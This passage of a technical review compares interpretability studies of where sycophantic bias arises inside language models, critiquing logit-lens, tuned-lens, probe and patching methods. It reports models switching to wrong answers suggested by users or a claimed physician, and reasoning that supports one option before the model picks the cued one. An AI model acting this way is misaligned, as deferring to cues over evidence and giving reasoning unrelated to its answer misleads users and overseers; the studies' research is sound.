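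But Llama has only 32 layers, and after the last one only the final normalisation and the unembedding remain. Replacing the state at the answer position there gives the other prompt's output almost by construction, wherever in the network the bias arose. The 47% is also close to Llama's agreement on ordinary cued prompts in which users described their expertise, which was 46% to 49%. Qwen has 28 layers, so a patch at layer 27 leaves only one layer to run and has nearly the same problem.

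Patching at layers 16 to 19 would have properly tested the turning point. Chen and colleagues' patching results suggest that the opinion reaches the answer position before the logit lens shows it.

### A physician's opinion

In the same experiments, users' claimed expertise seemed to make little difference. Llama agreed with 48.7% of opinions from self-described beginners and 45.8% from users who claimed advanced expertise. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found a large effect of status with a different kind of hint. They used US medical licensing questions and added a line after the options saying that a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician "thinks the answer is B". All four endorsed the same wrong option.

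The physician's hint lowered accuracy to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B, and hints from people of lower status had less effect. The size of the drop is unclear. The paper describes these figures as accuracy on questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, so accuracy without a hint should be 100%, but the paper gives it as roughly 60%.

Joswin and colleagues suggest several reasons why their result differs from the earlier one. Their personas hold recognised medical roles that match the subject of the questions, and the hint attributes the view to someone else, whereas Wang's users described their own expertise. Wang and colleagues' tables support the last reason. When the opinions were reworded in the third person, agreement was 6 to 11 percentage points higher at the advanced level than at the beginner level in all four instruction-tuned models.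 In Llama it rose from 23.9% to 35.3%.

Joswin and colleagues used the logit lens to track the probabilities of the correct and hinted letters. They use "peak layer" to mean the crossover point, the first layer from which the hinted letter's probability stays at least 0.05 above the correct letter's under the physician's hint. This was layer 17 of 32 in Llama, layer 28 of 42 in Gemma and layer 29 of 36 in Qwen. In Gemma, the curves for all four people stayed close to the no-hint curve up to that layer. Then, under the physician's hint, the correct letter's probability fell sharply and the hinted letter's rose sharply.

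The method produces part of this pattern. The appendix restricts these curves to flips, which guarantees a crossover. A letter also cannot lead by 0.05 until its own probability reaches at least 0.05. If the probabilities are computed over the whole vocabulary, a preference for B over D could grow for many layers without showing in the plot.

Joswin and colleagues go further and argue that the hint erases the correct answer from the model's activations. They trained probes to identify the correct letter on plain prompts, then applied them to hinted prompts. On flipped questions in Gemma, probe accuracy fell from above 0.9 to about 0.05. Erasure alone should have lowered it only to about 0.25, the level of random guessing. The probe was instead consistently picking a wrong letter, which they themselves attribute to the hinted answer now occupying the directions the probe reads.

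A probe trained on plain prompts can fail on hinted ones even if the model hasn't erased the correct answer. When a model answers a plain prompt correctly, the correct letter is also the one it is about to produce, so the probe may have learned to detect the upcoming answer. The correct answer could still be present in other directions. To rule this out, a researcher would have to train a new probe on the hinted activations and show that it also fails.

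*Not Just RLHF* gives a useful comparison. It put a model under pressure from simulated peers, whose verdict reached the model in different roles in the conversation. It also trained probes on plain prompts and kept them fixed. In the five conditions below, the probe's accuracy at layer 32 nearly matches the share of questions on which the model didn't give in:

| Pressure | Model did not give in | Probe accuracy at layer 32 | Onset layer |
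|---|---|---|---|
| Tool role, weak | 0.25% | 0.5% | 14 |
| Tool role, strong | 2.0% | 0.8% | 16 |
| Assistant role, strong | 2.25% | 1.5% | 17 |
| Assistant role, weak | 7.0% | 5.5% | 17 |
| Anonymous peers, strong | 19.0% | 18.3% | 17 |

At the last layer, a researcher learns little from the probe beyond what the model answered. The paper calls an accuracy below chance "substitution" and distinguishes it from suppression of the correct answer. It computes onset layers with a lens restricted to the four letters, so a low total probability for the letters can't delay the onset. A small lead can still be noise, so the paper requires a gap above 0.03 for at least three layers in a row.

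Joswin and colleagues also ran an intervention that says more about timing. For each flipped question they subtracted the plain activation at the answer position from the activation with the physician's hint, and added the difference to the plain run at the crossover layer:

$$h^{\text{plain}} + \left(h^{\text{physician}} - h^{\text{plain}}\right) = h^{\text{physician}}$$

The paper describes this as adding a vector, but it amounts to activation patching because the result is exactly the hinted activation. The patch flipped 63% to 82% of the answers, depending on the model. So on most of these questions, the answer position held enough information by the crossover layer to produce the hinted answer, with no hint anywhere else in the prompt. On the rest, the hinted answer may have depended on later layers reading the hint again.

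The average of these differences over all questions had no more effect than a random vector, flipping at most 7% of answers. Joswin and colleagues conclude that the signal is tied to the content of each question. A simpler possible explanation is that the hinted letter varies from question to question, so the average mixes pushes toward A, B, C and D. Averaging separately for each hinted letter would show which explanation is right.

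### When reasoning comes before the answer

All of these readings depend on the next token being the answer. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* extends them to models that reason before answering. It interrupts the reasoning, appends "Therefore, the best answer is (" and reads the scores of the option letters at that point. It uses a tuned lens on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and compares the score of the option that the model chose on the plain prompt with the score of the cued option. The model's choice on the plain prompt can be wrong, so the gap between the two scores doesn't always involve the correct answer.

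The cue was either a user's opinion or a remark that a Stanford professor had suggested an answer. For questions with a correct answer that the model had originally found, the table gives the share on which it switched to the cued option:

| Model | Opinion, direct answer | Opinion, with reasoning | Professor, direct answer | Professor, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
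| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Reasoning reduced the bias in the three open models and increased it in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. A reduction doesn't always mean that the model returned to its original answer, and the gap between two letters can't show when it moved to a third option instead. Over the whole dataset, Llama moved to a third option on 4% of questions that included a user's opinion when it answered directly, and on 31% when it reasoned first.

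The study first took readings before the model had written any reasoning. On plain prompts, neither option led in the early and middle layers, and then the model's plain answer gained a large lead. On cued prompts, the cued option was ahead by the final layer. Its lead was smaller when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the instruction alone seems to weaken the bias. But the appended phrase cuts the model off where it would normally start to reason, so the reading shows what it would answer if forced, on an unusual prompt.

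Next, the study divided the reasoning on cued prompts into ten equal parts and repeated the reading after each. It sorted the questions into four groups according to the final answers with and without reasoning:

| Group | Direct answer | Answer after reasoning | Change during reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent sycophancy | Cued | Cued | The cued option's lead grows |
| Corrected by reasoning | Cued | Plain choice | The lead passes to the plain choice |
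| Induced by reasoning | Plain choice | Cued | The lead passes to the cued option |
| Consistently unbiased | Plain choice | Plain choice | Little change |

The study concludes that the input doesn't determine the outcome and that the bias develops as the model reasons. But much of this result follows from how the questions were sorted. In the corrected and induced groups, the answers before and after reasoning differ by definition, so the gap must change sign at some point. The growing lead in the persistent group is better evidence, because the sorting didn't require that lead to grow.

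Growth during reasoning is different from growth across layers. Once the model has written an argument for the cued option, that argument becomes part of the context and can make the option more likely, even if no layer amplifies the original cue. The study's step-by-step curves also cover only cued prompts, so they can't isolate the cue's effect.

The written reasoning isn't a reliable guide to the gap either. When reasoning corrected the answer, the text usually didn't mention the cue. When the model chose the cued answer on questions that had a correct answer, the most common flaw was an abrupt switch, in which the reasoning supported another option, or none, and the model then chose the cued one. Joswin and colleagues give an example in which Gemma derived the same correct urine values for a diabetic patient with and without the physician's hint. With the hint, it then chose an option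 whose values contradicted that reasoning. They give only selected examples of this kind, so the frequency is unknown. In such cases, the bias may take effect when the model picks the letter, after the reasoning is complete.

### Growth or first visibility

The studies use different cues and measures, but the layers they report fall into a pattern when they are grouped by model:

| Model | Study | Layer | What happens there |
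|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wang and colleagues | 16–19 of 32 | Decision scores separate |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Joswin and colleagues | 17 of 32 | Hinted letter takes a lasting lead |
| Llama-3.1-8B | *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* | 19 of 32 | Early, clear shift in preference |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wang and colleagues | 22 of 28 | Preference shifts to the opinion |
| Qwen2.5-7B | *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* | 23 of 28 | Early, clear shift in preference |
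| Qwen3-8B | Joswin and colleagues | 29 of 36 | Hinted letter takes a lasting lead |
| Gemma-2-9B | Joswin and colleagues | 28 of 42 | Hinted letter takes a lasting lead |
| Gemma-2-9B | *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* | 20 of 42 | Early, clear shift in preference |

In Llama the change comes just past the middle of the network, and in the Qwen models about 80% of the way through. "Late" therefore refers to different depths in different models, and the depth seems to depend more on the model than on the cue. The two Gemma values are further apart. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* chose its layers partly because a second analysis tool was available for them, which may explain some of the difference.

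The lens begins to show a clear preference at similar depths on plain prompts. Wang and colleagues' curves for Llama separate around layers 16 to 19, favoring the correct answer when the prompt has no opinion and the suggested answer when it does. The layers in the table may be where a model turns any multiple-choice answer into a letter, with or without a bias.

The evidence that bias grows in late layers is strongest in GPT-J. The difference between prompts with correct and rotated labels widens after the critical layer, and removing attention heads after layer 16 narrows it. If the late layers only read out a bias that was already complete at the answer position, that wouldn't explain why heads that attend to the earlier labels still matter. However, GPT-J is an old model, the evidence comes from wrongly labelled examples, and the same removal had no effect in GPT-NeoX-20B.

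The evidence is weaker for opinions. The best of it comes from the tuned-lens curves, which measure logit gaps on both plain and cued prompts. The gaps for the two kinds of prompt diverge in the later layers. A tuned lens should also detect some early-layer information that the ordinary lens misses, but it can miss information too. Wang and colleagues' decision scores show when the ranking of the options changes, but not whether the cue effect keeps growing afterwards. Joswin and colleagues' crossover marks when a lead becomes visible in probabilities, and their intervention suggests that the outcome is largely determined at the answer position by then.

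None of these studies reports re-amplification. GPT-J's accuracy with rotated labels rises and then falls across the layers, but this pattern is measured on the misleading prompt alone. Accuracy starts to fall as the gap between this prompt and the correctly labelled one first opens, so there is no earlier gap for the late layers to restore.

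## Late growth in unbiased answers and in other kinds of bias

### Correct answers also grow late

A cued answer may pull ahead in the late layers simply because any answer the model chooses does so. To test this, researchers can apply the logit lens to questions that contain no cue and that the model answers correctly. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) analysed only such questions in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, using three small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. They tested the models on two standard benchmarks and an easy task of their own, in which the prompt states that corn is yellow and then asks for the colour of corn.

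To find which layer determines the model's answer letter, researchers wrote versions of each question that differ only in the position of the correct option, so that the right answer is A in one version and B in another. They then copied the vector at the last prompt token from one version into the other, one layer at a time. In Olmo, which has 32 layers, the answer switched to the other letter when they copied the vector at layer 24, and the later layers did not reverse the switch. A single attention head in layer 24 was responsible for the effect.

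The logit lens shows the chosen letter making its largest gains a little later, at layers 26 and 29. The MLPs raise all four letters by similar amounts, while the attention heads in layers 26, 27 and 29 widen the gap between the chosen letter and the rest. Only one to four of the 32 heads in a layer give any letter a noticeable score. So a correct answer on a plain prompt has the same late rise as a cued answer on a cued prompt, and the same delay between the layer where patching can change the answer and the layers where the lens shows it clearly.

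The size of the rise is a poor measure of how accurately the model answers. Olmo's chosen letter ends up with nearly all of the probability when the prompt includes three solved examples, but not when it includes none, although accuracy is similar. In early checkpoints of the base Olmo model, the letters were already in the right order on the colour task, but the gaps between them were small, and further training widened them. Two models can therefore give the same answers with very different late growth, so it is risky to compare the steepness of bias curves between models.

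When the options have the unusual labels Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen first give noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which aren't among the options. They then switch abruptly to the letters in the prompt, at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 of 28 in Qwen. The late layers here remove a tendency that appears in the middle layers. This doesn't happen with the labels 1 to 4. Qwen also leans toward A at layer 20 with the ordinary labels, whichever letter is correct. Someone who looked only at the cued run could mistake this kind of preference for an effect of the cue.

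### What a plain prompt can and can't rule out

The winning letter's lead grows in the late layers even without a cue, so a rising gap on the cued prompt is not evidence of amplified bias. Only growth in the cue effect, which subtracts the plain prompt's gap at the same layer, can be such evidence. But the findings of Wiegreffe and colleagues also reveal a weakness in this measure. If the late layers widen any existing lead, they push the plain gap further toward D and the cued gap further toward B, so the cue effect grows even if no component in those layers responds to the cue.

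A third version of the question uses Chen and colleagues' label swap to make B the correct answer, with no opinion in the prompt. It shows how much the late layers widen a preference for B that doesn't come from a stated opinion. The numbers below are invented.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap on the plain prompt, D correct | −1 | −6 |
| Gap with labels swapped, B correct | +1 | +6 |
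| Gap on the cued prompt, D correct, user suggests B | +0.5 | +3 |
| Cue effect | 1.5 | 9 |
| Effect of swapping the labels | 2 | 12 |

The cue effect and the effect of swapping the labels both grow sixfold, so the cue effect stays at 75% of the label-swap effect. This late growth matters for the output, because the model ends up giving B a probability of 0.95 in a two-way choice with D. But the late layers still treat the cued answer like any other answer. If the cued gap had ended at +6 instead, the share would have risen from 75% to 100%, and a researcher would have reason to look for a late component that specifically favours the cued answer.

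### Biases that grow late

Other kinds of bias offer a second comparison. If they all grow late, the pattern probably has little to do with cues.

Language models write small digits too often. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, connect this to training text, where small digits are more common. They built seven sets of arithmetic problems whose correct answers contain every digit equally often. The digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits Mistral-7B wrote, when 10% would have been right. The skew toward small digits was even stronger at the first wrong digit in an answer.

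Shao and colleagues then applied the lens to problems on which the model was uncertain, grouped by the digit it finally wrote. When that digit was 1, it had little advantage until the last few layers. Larger digits emerged earlier and more gradually. The way they selected problems partly explains the late growth. One criterion was an entropy above 3.0 at layer 26. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread, and its maximum for ten digits is 3.32 bits, so the digits in these samples were nearly tied at that layer. The digit the model wrote therefore had to gain its lead in later layers.

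The selection doesn't explain why small and large digits behave differently. A further analysis, more convincing on this point, starts from layers where 1, 3 and 6 are equally probable. From there, the probability of 1 rises faster than that of 3 or 6.

Shao and colleagues trace the late gain to MLP neurons. The neurons' combined preferences for the ten digits correlate at 0.949 with the frequency of those digits in a training corpus. Switching off the 0.01% of neurons that most favour the digit 1 reduced that digit's share of Llama2-7B's output on one task from 16.3% to 11.2%, so these neurons do promote the digit. It is less clear whether they cause many wrong answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same intervention corrected 5.0% of the answers on a task about integer roots, but overall accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points, so about 5.8% of the answers must have changed from right to wrong.

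Rana's forbidden words are closer to a cue, because an instruction such as "do not use the word Paris" puts the unwanted answer into the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers, which Rana numbers from 0 to 27. Up to layer 21, the lens gives the forbidden word a probability near zero in every condition. The curves for failures and successes separate between layers 22 and 27. For questions where the model would almost always give the word if nobody had forbidden it, the final probabilities are:

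| Outcome with the instruction | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses the word | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Model avoids the word | 0.93 | 0.22 |

The word's probability rises just as steeply when the prompt doesn't forbid the word. In these failures the instruction even lowers the final probability slightly, so the late rise is the ordinary growth of a natural answer, which the instruction didn't prevent. Looking only at the instructed run would suggest that mentioning the word caused the rise. Mentioning the word does raise its probability in other cases. In the 62 failures on questions where the word was unlikely to begin with, the instruction raised its probability by an average of 0.41. Overall, the instruction raised the probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Rana points out that part of this difference comes from the definition of a failure,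 since a model can only use the word if the word's probability stays high.

When the model obeys, the word's probability peaks around layer 25 and then falls. An experiment by Rana is good evidence that this suppression happens late. Rana replaced the vector at the answer position with the one from the run without the instruction. In runs where the model obeyed, replacing it after layer 24 or 25 raised the word's probability by at most 0.07, while replacing it after layer 26 raised it by 0.24, and after layer 27 by 0.38. The last figure is the instruction's full effect, because no layers remain after that point. The final two layers can therefore restore most of the suppression by themselves, presumably by attending to the instruction at earlier tokens, so in this case they do more than make an earlier decision visible.

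The third late pattern concerns a preference that the prompt does not state. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, used a message in which a user describes one harmless and one harmful task and flips a coin to choose between them. The text stops just before the user reports the result. Chat models tend to favour the side that leads to the harmless task, whereas a neutral predictor would give heads and tails equal chances. Nguyen measured the probability of that side minus that of the other, counting only heads and tails. Over 400 prompts that balanced the order of the tasks and the side of the coin, the difference averaged 0.66 for Qwen 2.5 14B, 0.58 for Qwen 2.5 32B and 0.08 for Llama 3.1 8B.

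The lens shows this bias emerging about halfway through Llama's layers. In the two Qwen models, it stays near zero until the final quarter of the layers, then rises steeply. It comes close to its maximum in the final tenth, then falls before the output. Nguyen found a similar fall in the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B, from a peak of 0.31 at about 90% of the depth to 0.10 at the end, and concluded that the final layer mostly cancels a preference the base model already has.

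The last step of these curves should be read with caution. Nguyen took the final point of each OLMo curve from a separate measurement of the model's output, and the Qwen curves also end at values measured this way. If that measurement and the lens reading count different spellings of "heads" and "tails", joining them can create a drop that no layer caused. Normalising over the two words can also produce a large difference between their probabilities while both words are still improbable.

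Nguyen also read the layers of versions of the models that other researchers had fine-tuned on harmful advice. This fine-tuning reduces or reverses the preference for the harmless task. In Llama, training on reckless sports advice produced a curve close to a mirror image of the original over the whole depth. In the Qwen models, the same kind of training produced a curve that followed the original until the final few layers, where it dropped below it.

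### Stereotypes that peak in the middle

Stereotypes seem to be an exception to the pattern. Xia (2025), in *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions with a stereotyped option, an anti-stereotyped option and an unrelated one, with and without a preceding sentence of context that favours the stereotype. On StereoSet, a benchmark of stereotypes about gender, race and profession, Llama chose the stereotyped option 61% of the time with the context and 19% without it, and Qwen chose it 63% and 17% of the time. The cue therefore has a large effect on the output, and the condition without context provides a plain prompt.

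Xia reports that the bias peaks at layers 15 to 20 in Llama and layers 12 to 15 in Qwen and stays level afterwards. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that compares two probability distributions. In the formula behind these curves, however, Xia applies it to the probability of option A and the probability of option B on the same cued prompt:

$$\mathrm{JSD}_\ell = \mathrm{JSD}\left(P_\ell(A \mid \text{context})\,\|\,P_\ell(B \mid \text{context})\right)$$

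Those are two numbers, not two distributions, so the formula is not well defined as written. Treating each number as the probability of a yes-or-no event could fix this. The result would show how far apart the two options are but not which one leads, and it would leave out the plain prompt.

Later in the same paper, Xia uses a second version that compares the distribution over the whole vocabulary with and without the context. This version is well defined, but Xia searches for its peak only from layer 15 onward, which excludes most of the range where Qwen's peak is supposed to be. Like the KL divergence, this second version also picks up changes unrelated to the options.

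Even a correct Jensen–Shannon divergence could level off while the bias keeps growing, because it can't exceed 1 bit. Suppose the lens gives the stereotyped option a probability of 0.99 with the context and 0.01 without it, and the anti-stereotyped option gets the remaining probability in each case. The divergence is 0.92 bits and the cue effect is 9.2. If the stereotyped option's probabilities become 0.999 and 0.001 at a later layer, the divergence rises only to 0.99 bits, while the cue effect rises by half, to 13.8. A plateau in the divergence is therefore weak evidence that late layers do not change the bias.

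### Suppression in the last layers

Two studies report that late layers suppress something, which in *MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) is the association between Muslims and violence. *MIRAGE* pairs each prompt about a Muslim with one that differs only in the religious identity. At each layer, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two prompts' total probabilities for 24 violent words. This design suits the purpose because the ratio removes growth that both prompts share, much as the cue effect does. In three large open models, the association reportedly appears around layer 7 to 9 and drops toward zero in the last few layers, which would fit safety training that acts only near the output.

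That conclusion remains a hypothesis. The paper describes a suitable test, but its numbers can't be used as evidence yet, because the limitations section calls the numerical results placeholders and the captions of the main charts call the results illustrative. The reported results are also inconsistent. The text places the drop in the final two to four layers, but in the table it starts six layers before the end in Llama. The same table lists Llama's rate of violent completions as 18.7%, while the main results list it as 24%.

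Datta and colleagues report that models compute how often a letter occurs in a word and then suppress the correct count in the last layers. Linear probes recovered the count from the vector at the end of the word with more than 80% accuracy at most layers, even when the model answered wrongly. Accuracy was lower at the answer position of Qwen2.5-3B, so some of the information had been lost by that point.

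To locate the suppression, Datta and colleagues took about 100 wrong answers and tracked the difference between two probabilities, that of the model's count minus that of the correct count. In Qwen2.5-3B, this difference grew by about 4 percentage points in the second-to-last layer's MLP, 9 in the last layer's attention heads and 8 in that layer's MLP. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, it grew by about 7.5 points, almost all of it in the last MLP.

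This measure can't distinguish a drop in the correct count's probability from a rise in the wrong count's probability. If the correct count's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.20 while the wrong count's rises from 0.05 to 0.60, the difference grows from 0 to 0.40, although nothing has suppressed the correct count. The difference must also be positive at the last layer, because every example ends in a wrong answer. Both probabilities are usually tiny in the early layers, so some late increase is nearly guaranteed.

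Qwen2.5-3B answers "1" to almost every counting question, so what Datta and colleagues call late suppression of the correct count may instead be late growth of the digit 1. Shao and colleagues found this in arithmetic, where late MLPs were also among the causes. Plotting the logit of the correct count separately would show whether it ever falls.

### Models, biases or measures

| Study | What changes | Measure | Reported pattern |
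|---|---|---|---|
| Wiegreffe and colleagues | Correct letter | Logits and probabilities of the letters | Olmo selects it at layer 24 of 32 and raises it afterwards |
| Shao and colleagues | Small digits | Digit probabilities on uncertain samples | Rise in the last few layers |
| Rana | Forbidden word | Probability with and without the instruction | Flat to layer 21 of 28, then separates |
| Nguyen | Preference for harmless tasks | Difference between two normalised probabilities | In Qwen, rises in the last quarter, peaks and falls back |
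| Xia | Stereotyped option | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Peaks in the middle, then stays level |
| Mohammad and Sheikh | Anti-Muslim association | Log ratio between matched prompts | Appears early, falls at the end (placeholder numbers) |
| Datta and colleagues | Correct letter count | Written minus correct probability, wrong answers only | Gap widens in the last two layers |

As with cues, the layer at which a preference first becomes readable seems to depend mainly on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, user opinions separate the options at layers 16 to 19, the stereotype measure peaks at layers 15 to 20, and the preference for harmless tasks appears from about the middle layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, opinions take effect at layer 22 or 23 of 28, and forbidden words separate from layer 22 onward. The smaller Qwen model that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested, which also has 28 layers, switches to unusual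 option labels at layer 23. The larger Qwen models show the harmlessness preference only in their final quarter. These biases have little in common, so their similar depth within each model probably reflects where that model turns any preference into a next token.

Xia's peak for Qwen2.5-7B, at layers 12 to 15, is the exception. Wang's opinion curves and Rana's forbidden-word curves for the same model separate much later. The undefined formula is a more likely reason for the early peak than a difference in how stereotypes work, since Xia's result for Llama agrees with the others.

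The trend after the onset depends heavily on the measure and on how the researchers chose their examples. A bounded divergence levels off, a difference between probabilities on wrong answers has to rise, and in a sample of undecided cases the answer has to emerge late. Changes in the size of the residual stream can also distort the curves. Accounting for these effects weakens most of the evidence for a plateau or for suppression, but late growth remains common and also occurs in correct answers.

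The content of the prompt can still change the direction of the late change. Rana's runs in which the model obeys an instruction to avoid a word show a real late fall, which patching confirms. A similar mechanism could in principle reduce a cued answer if the prompt told the model to ignore the user's opinion. None of the curves shows a cue's effect falling and then growing again. The closest case is in Olmo, where all the valid answer letters dip briefly at layer 28 before the final rise. The model answers those questions correctly and they contain no cue, so a similar dip in a cued run would have to be compared with a run without the cue before the recovery could be called re-amplification.

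## How far the lens itself can be trusted

The logit lens assumes that a direction that represents B at the last layer also represents B at earlier layers. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that each layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation, and that only the last layers have to align with the unembedding. If earlier layers store a bias in other directions, it can look as if the bias grew late.

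### How the shared coordinates fail

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, wrote the model's output as a function of any earlier layer. With $F_k$ for everything that layer $k$ adds:

$$z = W_U \cdot \mathrm{Norm}\left(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k\right)$$

The logit lens replaces the sum of the later layers' outputs with zero. Belrose and colleagues consider zero an arbitrary choice, because the later layers may add nearly the same large vector on every prompt. The model can rely on that vector, and without it the unembedding receives an input unlike those it received in training.

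The directions also change with depth, which Belrose and colleagues call representational drift. For each layer of Pythia 12B, they computed a covariance matrix, which records how much the coordinates vary and which of them vary together, and then compared the matrices between layers. Two coordinates with extreme variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison. Once they removed these, layers were less similar the further apart they were. The final layer often differs sharply from the layers just before it, so the coordinates may change most at the depth where many bias curves rise. However, a covariance matrix summarises all directions at once, so it doesn't show whether the one direction that separates B from D has moved.

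The logit lens is more reliable on some models than on others. It works reasonably well on GPT-2, but on GPT-Neo-2.7B it produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32, even in a version that keeps the model's last layer. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token at that position.

The plain and cued prompts for the helium question both end with an opening bracket, so the bracket is the input token at the answer position. If the bracket dominates the lens reading, a plot of probabilities can hide a lead for B, though the logit gap may still show it.

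Belrose and colleagues also found that the logit lens systematically favours some tokens. They averaged the probability the lens gives each token over many positions in ordinary text, and did the same for the model's real output. If the lens were unbiased, the two averages would match. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between them was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, and the bias disappeared only at the very end of the network. By comparison, the divergence between the averaged final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B is 0.0068 bits, although the larger model is about 75 times the size of the smaller.

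Anyone who knows the direction of such a bias can predict, without seeing the prompt, how the reading will change in later layers. If the lens scores B too low in the middle layers, B's score will appear to rise in the later layers on every question, whether or not a user suggested B. Belrose and colleagues therefore argue that the curve can't be treated as a belief that the model updates as it gathers evidence.

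### The tuned lens

The remedy in the same paper is the tuned lens, which adds a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and a learned vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\right)$$

The vector stands in for the average contribution of the later layers, and the matrix translates one layer's coordinates into those of the last. Belrose and colleagues left the model itself unchanged and trained only these corrections on ordinary text. The objective was to bring each layer's reading as close as possible to the model's final distribution $p$:

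$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell)\right]$$

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's predictions rather than the true next token, so learning facts that the model hasn't learned would not lower its training loss. It had much less token bias than the logit lens and predicted text better in all the models tested. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. Its KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna itself. Researchers may therefore be able to use one lens to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, which avoids differences that come from training two lenses.

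Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) raise the main objection to the tuned lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They argue that its training objective rewards anything in the vector that correlates with the final output, whether or not the later layers use it. One of their prompts requires Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out "Mars" as an unstated step before answering "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network and never ranked "Mars" first, although "Mars" appeared at lower ranks in some layers. The logit lens showed both words, but gave only meaningless fragments before about 58%.

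This tendency to jump ahead could distort a bias curve in two ways. First, at layer 8, the answer position may hold only a trace of the fact that the prompt mentioned B. In ordinary text, a recently mentioned token is more likely to come next, so the tuned lens can learn to turn this trace into a higher score for B. The cued prompt would then show an early bias even if the later layers did not use the trace. Second, if the model's preference briefly shifted to D in the middle layers before settling on B, a lens trained to match the final answer might show B throughout and hide the fall in bias that a claim of re-amplification depends on.

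In the earliest layers, the tuned lens may add nothing to a comparison of two prompts. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the learned matrix hardly changes the reading. Nearly all of the lens's advantage there comes from the constant vector $b_\ell$, which is the same for the plain and the cued prompt. A flat cue effect at those depths therefore repeats the logit lens reading and isn't independent evidence that the bias is absent. If Llama-3.1-8B behaves the same way, this also applies to the early part of the tuned-lens curves in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*.

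### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues propose a different correction, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. It became public in July 2026 together with a shorter post, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). It asks how a small change to the vector at one layer would change the final vector. For every pair of coordinates, the Jacobian gives the rate at which the final one responds to the earlier one. Since this rate depends on the prompt, Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over a thousand sequences of ordinary text, over all positions $t$ where the change could occur, and over all positions $t'$ from there on:

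$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, so that each direction keeps its meaning to the end.

The J-lens can reveal a bias at an earlier layer than the logit lens can. In the earlier example, the logit lens misses a component of size 3 at layer 10 because only layer 26 copies it into the direction that separates B from D. If layer 26 makes the same copy on ordinary text, $J_{10}$ includes it, and the J-lens finds the full 3 (before normalisation) at layer 10.

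But layer 26 might make the copy only when the prompt is a multiple-choice question with a suggested answer. Such prompts are rare in ordinary text, so the copy would hardly affect the average, and the J-lens would miss the component too. Gurnee and colleagues average to separate what a vector generally disposes the model to say from how the model uses it in a particular context. This averaging limits the J-lens as a tool for studying a bias that a particular kind of prompt creates.

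Their comparisons do favour the J-lens for finding intermediate steps. They assembled six kinds of task in which the model has to compute a known word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens found these words more reliably than the other lenses on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. On tasks with several steps, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate word changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. In Sonnet 4.5 the differences depended on depth:

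| Share of the network passed | Readings |
|---|---|
| 0–33% | All three lenses give mostly noise |
| 38–58% | The J-lens begins to show intermediate steps and the logit lens mostly doesn't |
| 62–92% | The logit lens shows them too and moves toward the J-lens |
| Last few layers | All three show the predicted next token |

The J-lens was also the worst of the three at predicting the next token, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues see this as a strength, since they want to expose the computation rather than predict its result. If B leads in a J-lens reading at layer 18, the model won't necessarily answer B. The average includes later positions, so B may score highly because the model is likely to mention it later, perhaps while explaining why the user is wrong. Gurnee and colleagues also tried a version restricted to the current position, which suits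 an answer letter better. Their main results held, but those results didn't concern hinted multiple-choice answers.

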